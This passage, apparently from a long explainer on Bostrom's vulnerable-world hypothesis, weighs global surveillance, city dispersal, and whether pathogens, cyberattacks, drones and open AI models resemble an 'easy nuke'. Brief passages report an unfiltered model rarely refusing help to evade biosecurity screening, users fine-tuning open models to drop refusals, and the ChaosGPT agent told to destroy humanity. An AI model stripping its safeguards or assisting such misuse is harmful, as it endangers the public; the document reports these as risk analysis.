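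Tyrannies have usually ended through revolt, a coup, defeat in war or the leader's death. The Panopticon would make revolts and coups much harder, and a world government would leave no rival state to defeat it in war. Bostrom adds that a ruler with automated police and robot workers would depend less on the population's cooperation, though he thinks such a ruler might also have less reason to kill people.

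His reply is that some added risk of tyranny could be worth accepting if the system prevents a much worse outcome. Many people would agree in a world of easy nukes, where the alternative is the almost certain loss of the cities. The choice is harder before anyone has discovered such a weapon. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that one will appear, and that building the system would certainly prevent the disaster but add a 5 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. The system would be worth building only if the disaster were more than five times as bad as the tyranny. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

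The officers would also be a risk. If one person in a million is willing to destroy a city, a force of 1.8 million would contain about two such people. Some airline pilots have crashed planes deliberately, even though employers screen them. At that rate, the force would contain about nine willing attackers. These officers would know exactly what the software missed. The usual safeguard is to have people check each other. Groves wanted an inspector in every atomic plant and another person to make certain that the inspector "was still my man". If two randomly chosen officers had to approve every decision to ignore a warning, two willing attackers would almost never end up on the same case. This wouldn't protect against a commander who could change the rules for the whole force.

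The economist Robin Hanson objects to how little attention Bostrom gives to the downsides of stronger policing and governance. Bostrom writes that he will say "almost nothing" about them, partly because they are already well known. Hanson doesn't mind him looking for benefits that others have missed, but thinks people should look just as hard for overlooked downsides. He also cites the legal saying that bad cases make bad law. He argues that an extreme and unlikely scenario for more government is hard to weigh against an equally extreme one for less, and worries that real institutions handle such scenarios particularly badly. He had also seen no data showing that individuals and small groups were becoming able to do more harm over time.

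Bostrom can fairly reply that he left the overall balance open and asked only that people add his consideration to the others. His argument also supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as destroying a city, and gives no reason to police drug use or political opinions. Hanson's complaint is still a good one, because a reader who remembers only the destroyed cities will find almost any amount of policing reasonable. It would also be hard to limit the system to preventing such attacks, since cameras used to look for bombs could also be used to watch protest meetings.

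### Building it in time

Bostrom thinks the obvious compromise, building the Panopticon only after somebody discovers a black ball, might come too late. A reliable system would take many years to build, while a blogger might explain how to misuse a new scientific result within days of its publication.

Manufacturing alone would take nearly seven years if factories made tags for everyone at the rate they now make smartphones, about 1.2 billion a year. At a hundred attacks a year, attackers would destroy almost 700 city centres before the last person received a tag. Governments could start sooner by taking over the phones that people already own, but a pocket would block the phone's camera, and a plotter could leave the phone at home.

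Bostrom's alternative is to build the system early and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of control that a future government would only have to switch on. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that the police may switch on only with a warrant. The police might obey the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would still be there when somebody less scrupulous took charge.

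Bostrom answers that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. US history offers some support for this, since Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. But a frightened government could also take over the careful system and remove its safeguards. Bostrom also thinks society could drift towards total surveillance without ever deciding to build it, as people accept one convenient or profitable form of monitoring after another. In that case, the main choice might be who controls the monitoring and under what rules.

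### Can surveillance protect liberty?

Bostrom hopes that better design could limit abuse. In what he calls "structured transparency", several independent parties must give permission before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. Cryptography could enforce some of these rules, so that no single official could break them.

Suppose seven institutions each hold a key, and opening a person's feed takes five of them. If each institution independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least five are is about 0.02 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if one institution held the only key. But if each also has a 10 per cent chance of failing to answer an urgent request, about 2.6 per cent of requests will get fewer than five answers and fail. That is too many for a system that has to stop 99.96 per cent of attacks.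 Officers could open feeds in an emergency and ask for permission afterwards, but then a corrupt officer could falsely declare an emergency. The calculation also assumes that the seven are independent, which would stop being true if a dictator appointed them all.

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could detect and prevent catastrophes while leaving people with liberties at least as good as today's. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, from mathematics where possible and from practical safeguards elsewhere, not a mathematical proof that a government will behave well. He offers no finished design and says people should be extremely hesitant to accept Bostrom's version.

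He is hopeful mainly because some surveillance systems do far less harm than others. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans, yet he is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, though he does not present them as models. He notes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, have rarely divided the work among groups with different motives, and have often faced no competition. Since designers have hardly tried these safeguards, he expects some large improvements would be easy to make.

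The comparison with Apple is weaker than it looks, because Apple's customers can buy another phone, but nobody could leave a worldwide Panopticon, which, unlike Apple, could have people arrested. Nielsen also mentions the messaging app Signal as an example of what designers can do when they put users first. But Signal protects its users by making their messages unreadable to the company, and the Panopticon has to be able to see what people are doing.

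The two aims could be compatible if the sensors looked only for the bomb's particular arrangement of glass, metal and battery, raised an alarm when they detected it, and immediately deleted everything else. They would not need data on anyone's name, politics or religion. Independent engineers could inspect the software, and updates would take effect only after several rival institutions had approved them. The sensors would still need a very low rate of false alarms, and attackers would look for arrangements that the sensors could not recognize. Each time attackers found one, the institutions would have to approve a broader search quickly, without letting the government add other search targets.

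## Could spreading people out limit the damage?

Policing everyone would have to work almost perfectly, because each bomb it failed to stop could kill 100,000 people. If people lived further apart, each bomb would kill fewer of them. Spreading out could keep the deaths from Hiroshima-sized bombs far below Bostrom's threshold, but it would help much less against hydrogen bombs and do little to protect ports and power plants.

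### People per square kilometre

The deaths from one bomb are roughly its lethal area multiplied by the density of the people around it:

k = lethal area × density

Spreading people out means that fewer of them are within the lethal area of any one bomb, even if it explodes without warning. Shelters make the lethal area smaller, but only for people who are inside them when the bomb explodes.

If the lethal area is 5 square kilometres, one bomb kills 100,000 people in a district with 20,000 people per square kilometre. At 1,000 per square kilometre it kills 5,000, and killing 15 per cent of humanity would take 30 attackers per million people instead of 1.5. The table uses 4.8 square kilometres for the standard bomb, a slightly smaller area derived from the Hiroshima figures, and 80 square kilometres for a one-megaton hydrogen bomb.

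| People per square kilometre | Deaths, standard bomb | Willing attackers needed | Deaths, one-megaton bomb | Willing attackers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21,000 | 100,000 | 1.5 per million | 1.7 million | 0.09 per million |
| 5,000 | 24,000 | 6 per million | 400,000 | 0.4 per million |
| 1,000 | 4,800 | 31 per million | 80,000 | 1.9 per million |
| 300 | 1,400 | 104 per million | 24,000 | 6 per million |

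There is plenty of land for spreading people out. At 1,000 people per square kilometre, everyone alive would fit into an area about the size of Brazil. They would live a little more densely than people in greater Atlanta, where about five million people live, mostly in houses with gardens. If everyone lived at that density and one person in a million set off a standard bomb, the bombs would kill about 0.5 per cent of humanity instead of 10 per cent.

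Attackers would look for places where people still gather, though. A full football stadium holds 70,000 people even in a thinly populated suburb, and airports, universities and big offices hold thousands. A dispersed society would have to guard these places or give them up.

Hydrogen bombs would undo most of the benefit of spreading out. At a density like Atlanta's, a one-megaton bomb would kill nearly as many people as the standard bomb kills in a crowded city centre. A government could instead move people into towns of 5,000, far enough apart that no bomb could reach two of them. Each bomb would then kill at most 5,000 people, whatever its yield. But the lethal area of a one-megaton bomb is about 10 kilometres across, so each town would need some 100 square kilometres to itself. Rehousing today's 3.7 billion city dwellers this way would take 740,000 towns and about half of the world's land,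 including Antarctica and the deserts.

### The plan to empty America's cities

American scientists began estimating the cost of dispersal within months of Hiroshima. Szilard told a Senate committee that relocating the United States' industries and population would take ten years and cost $20 billion a year, according to a press report, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. He thought the Soviet Union could do it in two or three years.

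The best-known plan came from the economists Jacob Marshak and Lawrence Klein and from Edward Teller, who had helped Szilard with his campaign for secrecy. All three were at the University of Chicago, and they published the plan in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 1946. Ptak (2010), a bookseller who thinks the plan was mad, says it would have moved everyone in cities of more than 50,000 people to new communities along the lines of a nationwide grid, which could bend to suit the terrain. The country would build 20 million homes in ten years, at a total cost of about $200 billion, or nearly nine tenths of a year's national output. The three would have liked to put whole cities underground but found that too expensive.

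Klein's calculations are in *Dispersal of Population, Government and Industries*, a set of memos among Szilard's papers. He valued what the country would have to rebuild at $132 billion in 1934 dollars, or a little over $190 billion at 1946 prices. This consisted of $43 billion of housing, $59 billion of private factories and other business premises, and $30 billion of government buildings and works. He left out land, demolition and what he called the "psychic" costs of breaking up communities. Klein thought the country could afford it without lowering its standard of living, because doing a tenth of the work each year would cost less than a third of what it had spent on munitions and construction at the height of the war. He also expected the building work to prevent a slump.

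A longer memo, apparently by the Chicago sociologist Louis Wirth, focuses more on the political problems. Limiting cities to 100,000 people would require 286 new ones, and a limit of 50,000 would require 703. The government would have to tell people and companies where they could not settle, and because each company's choice depends on what others do, government control would in practice be almost total. That control would have to last indefinitely to keep the cities from growing back. Wirth thought this would require either a revised constitution or a declared state of emergency, and concluded that the country should put its effort into world control of the bomb.

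### Is it cheaper to build more bombs?

Brodie thought the planners had not understood the economic and geographic reasons cities exist and grow where they do, and that a government order would not be enough to disperse New York. He discussed a "linear" city, which is a long ribbon perhaps a mile wide, and a "cellular" city, which is a group of small units several miles apart. Rearranged as a ribbon, New York would be as long as Pennsylvania.

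Brodie's main argument was about cost. One bomb could largely destroy a city three miles square, while the same city rebuilt one mile wide and nine miles long would take three. Two more bombs cost almost nothing compared with rebuilding a city, so the attacker would easily keep up. He had seen estimates of $300 billion for dispersal, and thought it would buy "at best a marginal diminution of vulnerability".

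An unsigned memo in *Dispersal of Population, Government and Industries* considers the case where all 66 million Americans in towns of 10,000 or more have moved into 6,600 towns of exactly 10,000 people, a size it describes as already too small for efficient industry. A rival could still destroy every town with 6,600 bombs. By the memo's estimate, twenty plutonium plants, costing about $5 billion in total, could make 1,000 bombs a year.

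This argument is weaker against easy nukes. A state that needs three times as many bombs can build them, but the number of lone attackers depends on how many people are willing to attack. If dispersal cuts the deaths per bomb to a twentieth, the same attackers kill a twentieth as many people unless they each set off more bombs. Some would, since anyone who can make a bomb in an afternoon could hide bombs in several towns, or escape after the first explosion and make another. But with people spread out, killing 100,000 of them would take about twenty successful bombs, and each would give the police another chance to catch the attacker.

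Brodie supported some dispersal. He wanted to move the industries most needed in a nuclear war out of the cities, encourage suburbs, turn slums into parks, and divide up water, power and medical services as shipbuilders divide a warship into compartments. He argued that a city's density matters more than its shape. A calculation in Szilard's papers supports this. If people live in towns on a square grid, and the towns are no farther apart than about twice the bomb's typical reach, a well-aimed bomb does almost the same damage as it would if everybody were evenly spread. If the towns are three times that reach apart, it does about 50 per cent more damage than it would with an even spread.

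### What the government actually did

By 1948 the idea had professional backing. Tracy Augur, a past president of the American Institute of Planners, proposed rebuilding cities as clusters of small ones. A newspaper item, *"Cluster City" For Atom Age*, describes four to five miles of open country between them. Panigyrakis (2022) reports in *Architects and the Atomic Age* that Augur argued dispersal would pay for itself by clearing slums and making industry more efficient. The architect Josep Lluís Sert, dean of design at Harvard, opposed him at a conference in 1953, saying that architects could not disturb the historical pattern of towns and that their big job was to redevelop the centres.

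The government had meanwhile chosen the far more modest policy of dispersing industry, which President Truman announced two years after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Galison's *War against the Center* traces the policy to the American analysts who studied the bombing of Germany. They had found that German aircraft production rose in 1944 despite heavy raids, partly because the factories had scattered into hundreds of sites.

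The policy applied only to new factories and kept them within the same economic region, so that no part of the country would gain at another's expense. A new plant was supposed to be 10 to 20 miles from any dense or heavily industrial district. To find those districts, local officials moved a transparent four-mile circle over a map and marked the places where it enclosed 200,000 residents or 16,000 workers in key industries. Companies that complied could write off their investment against tax more quickly and had a better chance of getting defense loans and contracts. By mid-1955, projects worth $30 billion had qualified for the tax benefit, and by early 1956 federal officials had approved 58 local surveys.

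Dispersal didn't empty any large city, and many of those factories would probably have moved to the edge of town anyway, where land was cheap. The suburbs would probably have grown anyway too. Dudley (2001), in *Defensive dispersal and the nuclear imperative in postwar planning*, describes the bomb as a potent argument for low-density building, urban renewal and the interstate highways, and thinks historians have neglected this argument. Galison agrees that the fear of bombs helped to justify dispersal and get it funded, but he also lists the housing shortage, land prices and racial tension among its causes.

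By the time the policy began to have results, the hydrogen bomb had made the distances it called for too short. In 1947, Time's *The New Improved Attack* had reported Teller's warning that future bombs might be a thousand times as powerful as the wartime ones, and he later helped design the hydrogen bomb himself. By the cube-root rule, a 25-megaton bomb has about 140 times the lethal area of the standard bomb, so a population would have to be spread over about 140 times as much land to suffer the same number of deaths.

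Hitch and Capron (1952) considered dispersal in *Implications of Potential Weapon Developments for Strategic Bombing and Air Defense*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute. They expected a 25-megaton bomb to flatten houses out to seven miles. If the country spent everything it produced above its current consumption on dispersal, by 1960 it would have a dispersed economy somewhat smaller than the one it started with. After the country had spent ten years dispersing its cities, the Soviet Union might also bomb the steelworks and refineries instead. Hitch and Capron recommended dispersing military bases and a few critical plants, storing weapons and food, and no longer resisting the drift to the suburbs.

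Dispersal remained under consideration for a while. A study for the Pentagon, *Military Technology and the Survival of Cities*, compared it with stronger buildings, active defenses and mixtures of all three. But long-range missiles let an attacker reach any number of towns within half an hour, and American strategy came to rely on the threat of retaliation, as Brodie had advised. That threat would not deter lone attackers with easy nukes, so a world facing them would have to reconsider plans, such as dispersal, that the United States dropped during the Cold War.

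### Can an economy do without cities?

Moving people out of cities would reduce economic output. If it halved world GDP for more than a decade, it would meet Bostrom's definition of the devastation it was meant to prevent.

Firms in a dense area can share suppliers, workers can find jobs that suit them, and people pick up ideas from one another. Economists have estimated the value of these benefits by comparing places of different density. Antonio Ciccone and Robert Hall found in 1996 that doubling the density of employment in an American county raises output per worker by about 6 per cent. Most other estimates of the gain from doubling a city's size or density are between 3 and 8 per cent.

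Going from 21,000 people per square kilometre to 1,000 means halving the density about 4.4 times. If each doubling of density raises output per worker by 6 per cent, output per worker would fall by 23 per cent. Using 3 to 8 per cent instead gives a fall of 12 to 29 per cent. The average loss would be smaller, because most people already live at densities below 21,000. At 6 per cent per doubling, density would have to fall by a factor of nearly 4,000 for that alone to halve output.

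These estimates may be too low for a world with no cities at all, because they compare places that trade with one another. A factory in a quiet county may depend on a bank in New York, a port in Los Angeles and engineers who trained in Boston. Wirth doubted that specialist shops, publishing houses and great medical centres could exist without a metropolis. People in Greater Atlanta can also live far apart because nearly every household has a car. Most people in Dhaka would need cars or very good buses before they could do the same.

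Rebuilding would be expensive too. The Chicago plan would have cost nearly nine tenths of a year's national output, and the same share of world output today is about $110 trillion. Spread over ten years, that is about 9 per cent of output a year, compared with the roughly 25 per cent that the world already invests. Construction counts towards GDP, so the spending would not bring the economy closer to Bostrom's threshold, but people would have less to live on while they paid for it.

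A planned dispersal would therefore probably reduce world output by much less than half. A sudden flight from the cities could reduce it more, because the old factories would stop long before anyone built new ones.

### Would people stay away?

Heavily bombed cities have tended to grow back. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Donald Davis and David Weinstein studied 114 Japanese cities, 66 of which American bombers had attacked in World War II. The raids destroyed almost half of the buildings in those 66 cities, and some lost half their population to death or flight. Yet the cities that shrank most during the war grew fastest after it, and within about fifteen years most had returned to their old rank by population. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their earlier growth trends, though Hiroshima took longer. Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland later found something similar in Vietnam,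 where the most heavily bombed districts were no poorer or less populated than others by about 2000.

People probably returned because the harbours, rivers, plains and roads that had made a place worth living in were still there, and because they expected their old neighbours and employers to come back. They would have the same reasons to return to the old sites after easy nukes.

Edward Glaeser and Jesse Shapiro, in *Cities and Warfare* (2002), distinguish three effects of violence on cities. People may gather in a city because they can defend it together, as they did behind medieval walls. They may leave because it is a target. And if attacks make travel slow and dangerous, they may prefer to live close to their work. Glaeser and Shapiro found that wars and terrorism had usually changed the shape of cities very little in the twentieth century. They expected only a small effect across America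 after September 2001, and thought downtown New York was the one place seriously at risk. With easy nukes, cities would be far better targets, and they would lose the advantage of common defense because the attacker could be a resident.

Japan's recovery is a poor guide because the people who moved back to Tokyo knew that the bombing was over. With easy nukes, people would have to weigh the higher pay in a city against a lasting risk of attack.

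A hundred standard bombs a year would kill 10 million people, or about one city dweller in 370. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million, so by a rough calculation that risk is equivalent to each resident losing $35,000 a year. Few Americans earn that much extra by working in a city, so most would probably want to leave. At ten attacks a year the equivalent loss is $3,500, and many would probably stay. If dispersal or policing made attacks rarer, people would start to move back, and the cities would become good targets again.

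Each person who returned would also make the place slightly more dangerous for everyone else, by adding to the number of people one bomb could kill. The newcomer would get the higher wage but bear only a small part of that extra danger. Cities would therefore grow larger than their residents would collectively choose, which is a reason to expect dispersal to need the permanent controls Wirth described. A government would have to stop people from building flats, opening large offices and perhaps holding festivals. This would be much less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera, and officials could spot new tower blocks from the air.

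### What dispersal leaves exposed

Homes are easier to spread out than the mines, dams and transport routes they depend on. The unsigned memo in *Dispersal of Population, Government and Industries* pointed out that 10,000 improved bombs could cover every American coal mine, oil well, iron mine and dam. It also listed critical sites that could not be moved, such as the Panama Canal, the locks between the Great Lakes at Sault Ste. Marie and the passes through the Rocky Mountains. Destroying a dam could also kill people downstream, perhaps far outside the bomb's lethal area. In 1975, the Banqiao dam in China and others around it failed during a storm, and the floods drowned about 26,000 people by the official count.

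Power stations were the weak point of Germany's dispersal. According to Galison, the American analysts concluded that attacks on 45 generating plants would have endangered the whole country, and that these plants, unlike the aircraft factories, could not be scattered. Solar panels and small generators would make it easier to scatter power generation today, though it would be somewhat less efficient. Ports would be harder to scatter, because large ships need deep water and cranes. A dispersed population would also have to move more goods over longer distances, so losing a port or a railway junction would hurt it more. The few hundred bombs that might halve world output today could probably still halve it after dispersal, even if they killed hardly anyone.

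Communications can survive much better. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, designed a telephone network with no centre that could route messages around damaged stations. Galison reports Baran's finding that with about three times the minimum number of links, nearly 75 per cent of stations would probably remain connected after an attack. Governments could spread out their officials in a similar way fairly cheaply. Hitch and Capron worried that almost every senior American official worked within a few miles of the Lincoln Memorial. They did not think complete protection was necessary, because a government that lost half its leaders could recover much more easily than one that lost nearly all of them.

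Fallout is the hardest problem for a dispersed world, since the dust would land on the countryside where people had gone to live and grow food. Suppose each standard bomb makes 100 square kilometres unfit for homes or farms for some years. If one person in a million attacked, the 8,200 bombs would spoil an area larger than Turkey. The rest of the world could probably manage without that land. At 1,000 people per square kilometre, it would take about 256,000 bombs to kill 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold, by blast and fire. Their fallout could cover an area more than half the size of the world's farmland, so famine would kill that many people well before the explosions did.

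## Does the case carry over to real technologies?

Every remedy so far is hampered by the same five features of Bostrom's bomb. It goes off instantly, releases enormous energy, uses ingredients found in every home, gives off nothing a detector could pick up, and can be made by one person. Some real technologies share several of these features, but none of the four in the table has all five.

| Feature | Engineered pathogens | Cyberattacks | Small armed drones | Openly released AI models |
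|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant effect | No, an epidemic takes weeks or months | Often | Yes | No, the harm comes through something else |
| Enormous energy | Not needed, because a pathogen multiplies | Not needed, because the target's own machines do the damage | No | No |
| Common ingredients | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the largest models need expensive computers |
| No detectable signature | No, tests can identify the disease | Partly, since intruders leave traces | Partly, since radar can pick up some drones | Yes, nobody sees what a private copy is doing |
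| One person is enough | Rarely, so far | Sometimes | Yes, for a small attack | Yes |
| Main defense | Vaccines, clean air, early detection | Software patches | Jamming, nets, walls | Defenses against whatever the model helps people do |

### Time to react

An engineered pathogen comes closest to Bostrom's bomb, and in one way it is worse, since a single release could in principle reach everybody. But it acts much more slowly. If 100 people have a disease and the number doubles every four days, the disease reaches a billion people in about three months. The standard bomb's effects reach the edge of its lethal area in less than three seconds.

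Defenders also don't have to stop every infection. If each patient infects three others on average, the outbreak shrinks once people prevent more than two thirds of those infections. A defense that stopped two thirds of nuclear bombs would still let the other third destroy cities. Several partly effective measures can therefore be enough against a disease. If cleaner indoor air prevented half of the infections and masks prevented half of the rest, each patient would infect only 0.75 others and the outbreak would die out. Buterin's preference for defensive technology makes far more sense for diseases than for bombs.

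Vaccines take longer. Regulators authorized the first widely tested Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and by then the disease had killed well over a million people. A deadlier virus could do much more damage in that time, so early detection matters a great deal. If cases double every four days, detecting an outbreak twelve days sooner means responding when there are an eighth as many cases.

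ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis with nine layers of defense. The analysts think that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker but mostly won't block a government, which others would have to deter. With easy nukes, a threat of retaliation might still restrain a government, but nothing would keep a lone attacker from getting the glass and batteries needed for a bomb.

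### What can a novice do in a laboratory?

Blocking lone attackers depends on the work staying difficult. AI language models, the technology behind chatbots, might make it easier. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a researcher writing for METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems. Nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments.

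*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do biology lab work. The 153 participants had hardly any laboratory experience. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), and the difference was not statistically significant.

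The AI models may still have helped a little. The group using them did better on four of the five tasks, and at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, more people in that group reached the step. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

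So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A real attempt would be harder, because the participants had a fully stocked laboratory and never had to combine the steps into one project, but a determined attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks.

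A low success rate is also less reassuring for a pathogen than for a bomb. If only 6 per cent of attempts with easy nukes succeeded, about 17 times as many people would have to try before deaths reached Bostrom's threshold. But if one successful pathogen attack could kill billions, a dozen independent attempts, each with a 6 per cent chance of success, would have about an even chance of causing that many deaths.

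Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, which a chatbot can't supply, explained only part of the trial's result. They reread the chats and laboratory notebooks from one of the tasks for RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 ended up using the wrong ones, and a few more used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and the success rate among them was 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among the 56.

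The AI models in the trial often gave bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so repeating the trial with current models could find a larger effect. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns biosecurity professionals not to rely on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

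### Where AI developers draw the line

The AI company Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches "CB-2" if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) puts the model above the first threshold and, with some uncertainty, below the second. Anthropic treats even its smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model. OpenAI applied a similar "High" level for biology and chemistry to its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

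In November 2026 Anthropic also placed the newer Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which specialists worked on difficult research problems with the model. No report from this or earlier exercises scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. But the graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier Claude model. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but isn't convinced that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

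SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reaches a similar view of OpenAI's latest model, calling it highly capable in biology but not distinctly more so than earlier models. The outside testers found that an early version, running without its external filters, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all such requests. The versions with full public safeguards had refused them throughout.

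The CB-1 threshold is more relevant to easy nukes because it concerns ordinary people rather than specialist teams. Models that reach it should worry governments, but help with a known weapon is still far from a recipe anyone could follow at home. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also stop people from using it. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development.

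### Software and drones

Cyberattacks are probably the easiest of these threats for one person to carry out, and AI is making them easier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains why Astra was the first model to which the company gave its highest rating for cybersecurity risk. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

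The harm from a cyberattack is usually easier to undo than the harm from a bomb. A hospital can use paper records for a while and restore its files from a backup. But a long power cut across a whole country could kill many people. Once a programmer has fixed a flaw, everyone who uses the program can install the same patch at almost no cost, whereas protecting a city from a bomb would require a separate shelter place for each resident.

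Defenders can use the same skills as attackers to find flaws. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents a model for finding and fixing them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how the company gave its strongest cybersecurity model first to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The public got a version that passes some risky questions to a weaker model. This is close to what Bostrom means by differential technological development, and it works only because defenders can use the head start to fix flaws. Some will still be too slow to install the fixes. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, used a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

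Small drones strike quickly and people can buy them almost anywhere, but they carry very little. A drone with one kilogram of explosive has about a fifteen-millionth of the standard bomb's energy. If a well-equipped attacker killed 1,000 people with a fleet of them, killing 15 per cent of humanity would take 150 such attackers per million people, a hundred times as many as with the standard bomb. Walls and nets can stop small drones, and jamming can stop some of them. Lone attackers with drones are a serious danger to a politician or a refinery, but hardly to civilization.

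### Is an open AI model like Szilard's secret?

Some developers publish their AI models so that anyone can download, run and change them. This looks a lot like the leak that Szilard feared. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies, and users can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't see those requests or block the people who make them.

Some people would try the worst thing they could think of. In 2023 somebody set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 (not an open model), ran some web searches and posted on Twitter. Its creator may have meant it as a joke, but Bostrom's list of motives includes people who just want to see what would happen.

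The comparison breaks down because a model supplies knowledge but not materials. Even with a perfect explanation of bomb design, an attacker would still need fissile material, the expensive part of a real bomb. A hacker needs no such material, and materials are a smaller obstacle in biology. The comparison with open release therefore fits cyberattacks best, though patches can help there, and nuclear weapons worst.

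There is some evidence on what open models can do in biology, but it goes out of date quickly. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares how well four open models find mistakes in laboratory protocols. The best model was right 25 per cent of the time, and the other three scored between 12 and 18 per cent. All four were first released in 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what today's open models can do.

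A delay between closed and open models can be useful. If an open model reaches a given level of hacking skill six months after a closed one, defenders have six months to find and patch the flaws the open model would find. For biology, six months is enough to stock masks and improve some ventilation, though not to refit every building. With easy nukes, six months would be nearly useless, because there would be no defense to install.

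### Could physics allow a real version?

Taken literally, Bostrom's recipe describes a heated windscreen. Some cars have fine metal wires between two layers of glass, and the battery sends a current through them to melt ice. Drivers have used these windscreens many millions of times without causing a nuclear explosion. Bostrom does say that the parts must be in a particular configuration, so his bomb would need something more than a heated windscreen has.

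The energy in a nuclear bomb is cheap. Nielsen calculates that electricity equal to a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000 at wholesale prices, so the energy for the standard bomb would cost less than $1 million. Real weapons can cost even less per kiloton. The American B83 hydrogen bomb, with a yield of up to 1.2 megatons, cost about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 prices, including its development. It cost less than the equivalent electricity because the energy was already inside the atomic nuclei. Nuclear weapons are expensive because the right nuclei are expensive to obtain.

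The cost of energy therefore doesn't rule out a cheap bomb. But the battery could only be the trigger, since a typical car battery stores about 0.6 kilowatt-hours and the standard bomb releases over 17 million. The rest would have to come from the atomic nuclei in the glass or the metal. Chemical reactions could not supply it, because even the most energetic explosives release only a few times as much energy per kilogram as TNT.

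Glass is mostly oxygen and silicon, whose nuclei could in principle release energy by fusing. But these nuclei repel each other so strongly that in stars they fuse only at temperatures above a billion degrees. A household battery gives each electron a few electronvolts of energy, while nuclear reactions usually involve millions. Physicists have studied ordinary materials at ordinary temperatures so thoroughly that a household route to a nuclear explosion now looks extremely unlikely. They could not have said this with the same confidence in 1933.

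A real equivalent might resemble the fire on Nielsen's planet of magnesium sand more than a bomb, though he checked the chemistry only roughly. Lightning and volcanoes have been starting fires on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, so anything here that a simple spark could set off would probably have gone off already.

People have used the same argument from survival against the possibility of "ice-9", a form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any ocean it touches. Nielsen replies that deliberate design can find what chance has missed. This reply is strongest where an enormous number of arrangements remain untested, as with genes or software, and weaker for glass, metal and batteries, which people have been combining on purpose for two centuries.

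Nielsen also came to think that whether a "recipe for ruin" exists depends partly on people's surroundings, not on physics alone as he had first thought. A virus that would cause a pandemic in one population may do little in another whose members are immune. Fire is less dangerous in a town with fireproof buildings and a fire brigade. If he is right, people can remove some vulnerabilities in advance by changing their surroundings, even when they don't know which danger will come. Cleaner air, for example, would help against many airborne diseases.

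### Are small groups becoming more dangerous?

As of 2018, Hanson had seen no data showing that small groups were becoming more destructive. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than 200 or 2,000 years earlier.

He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who plotted a lethality index by the military historian Trevor Dupuy. The index estimates how many people a weapon could kill in an hour under ideal conditions. It rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

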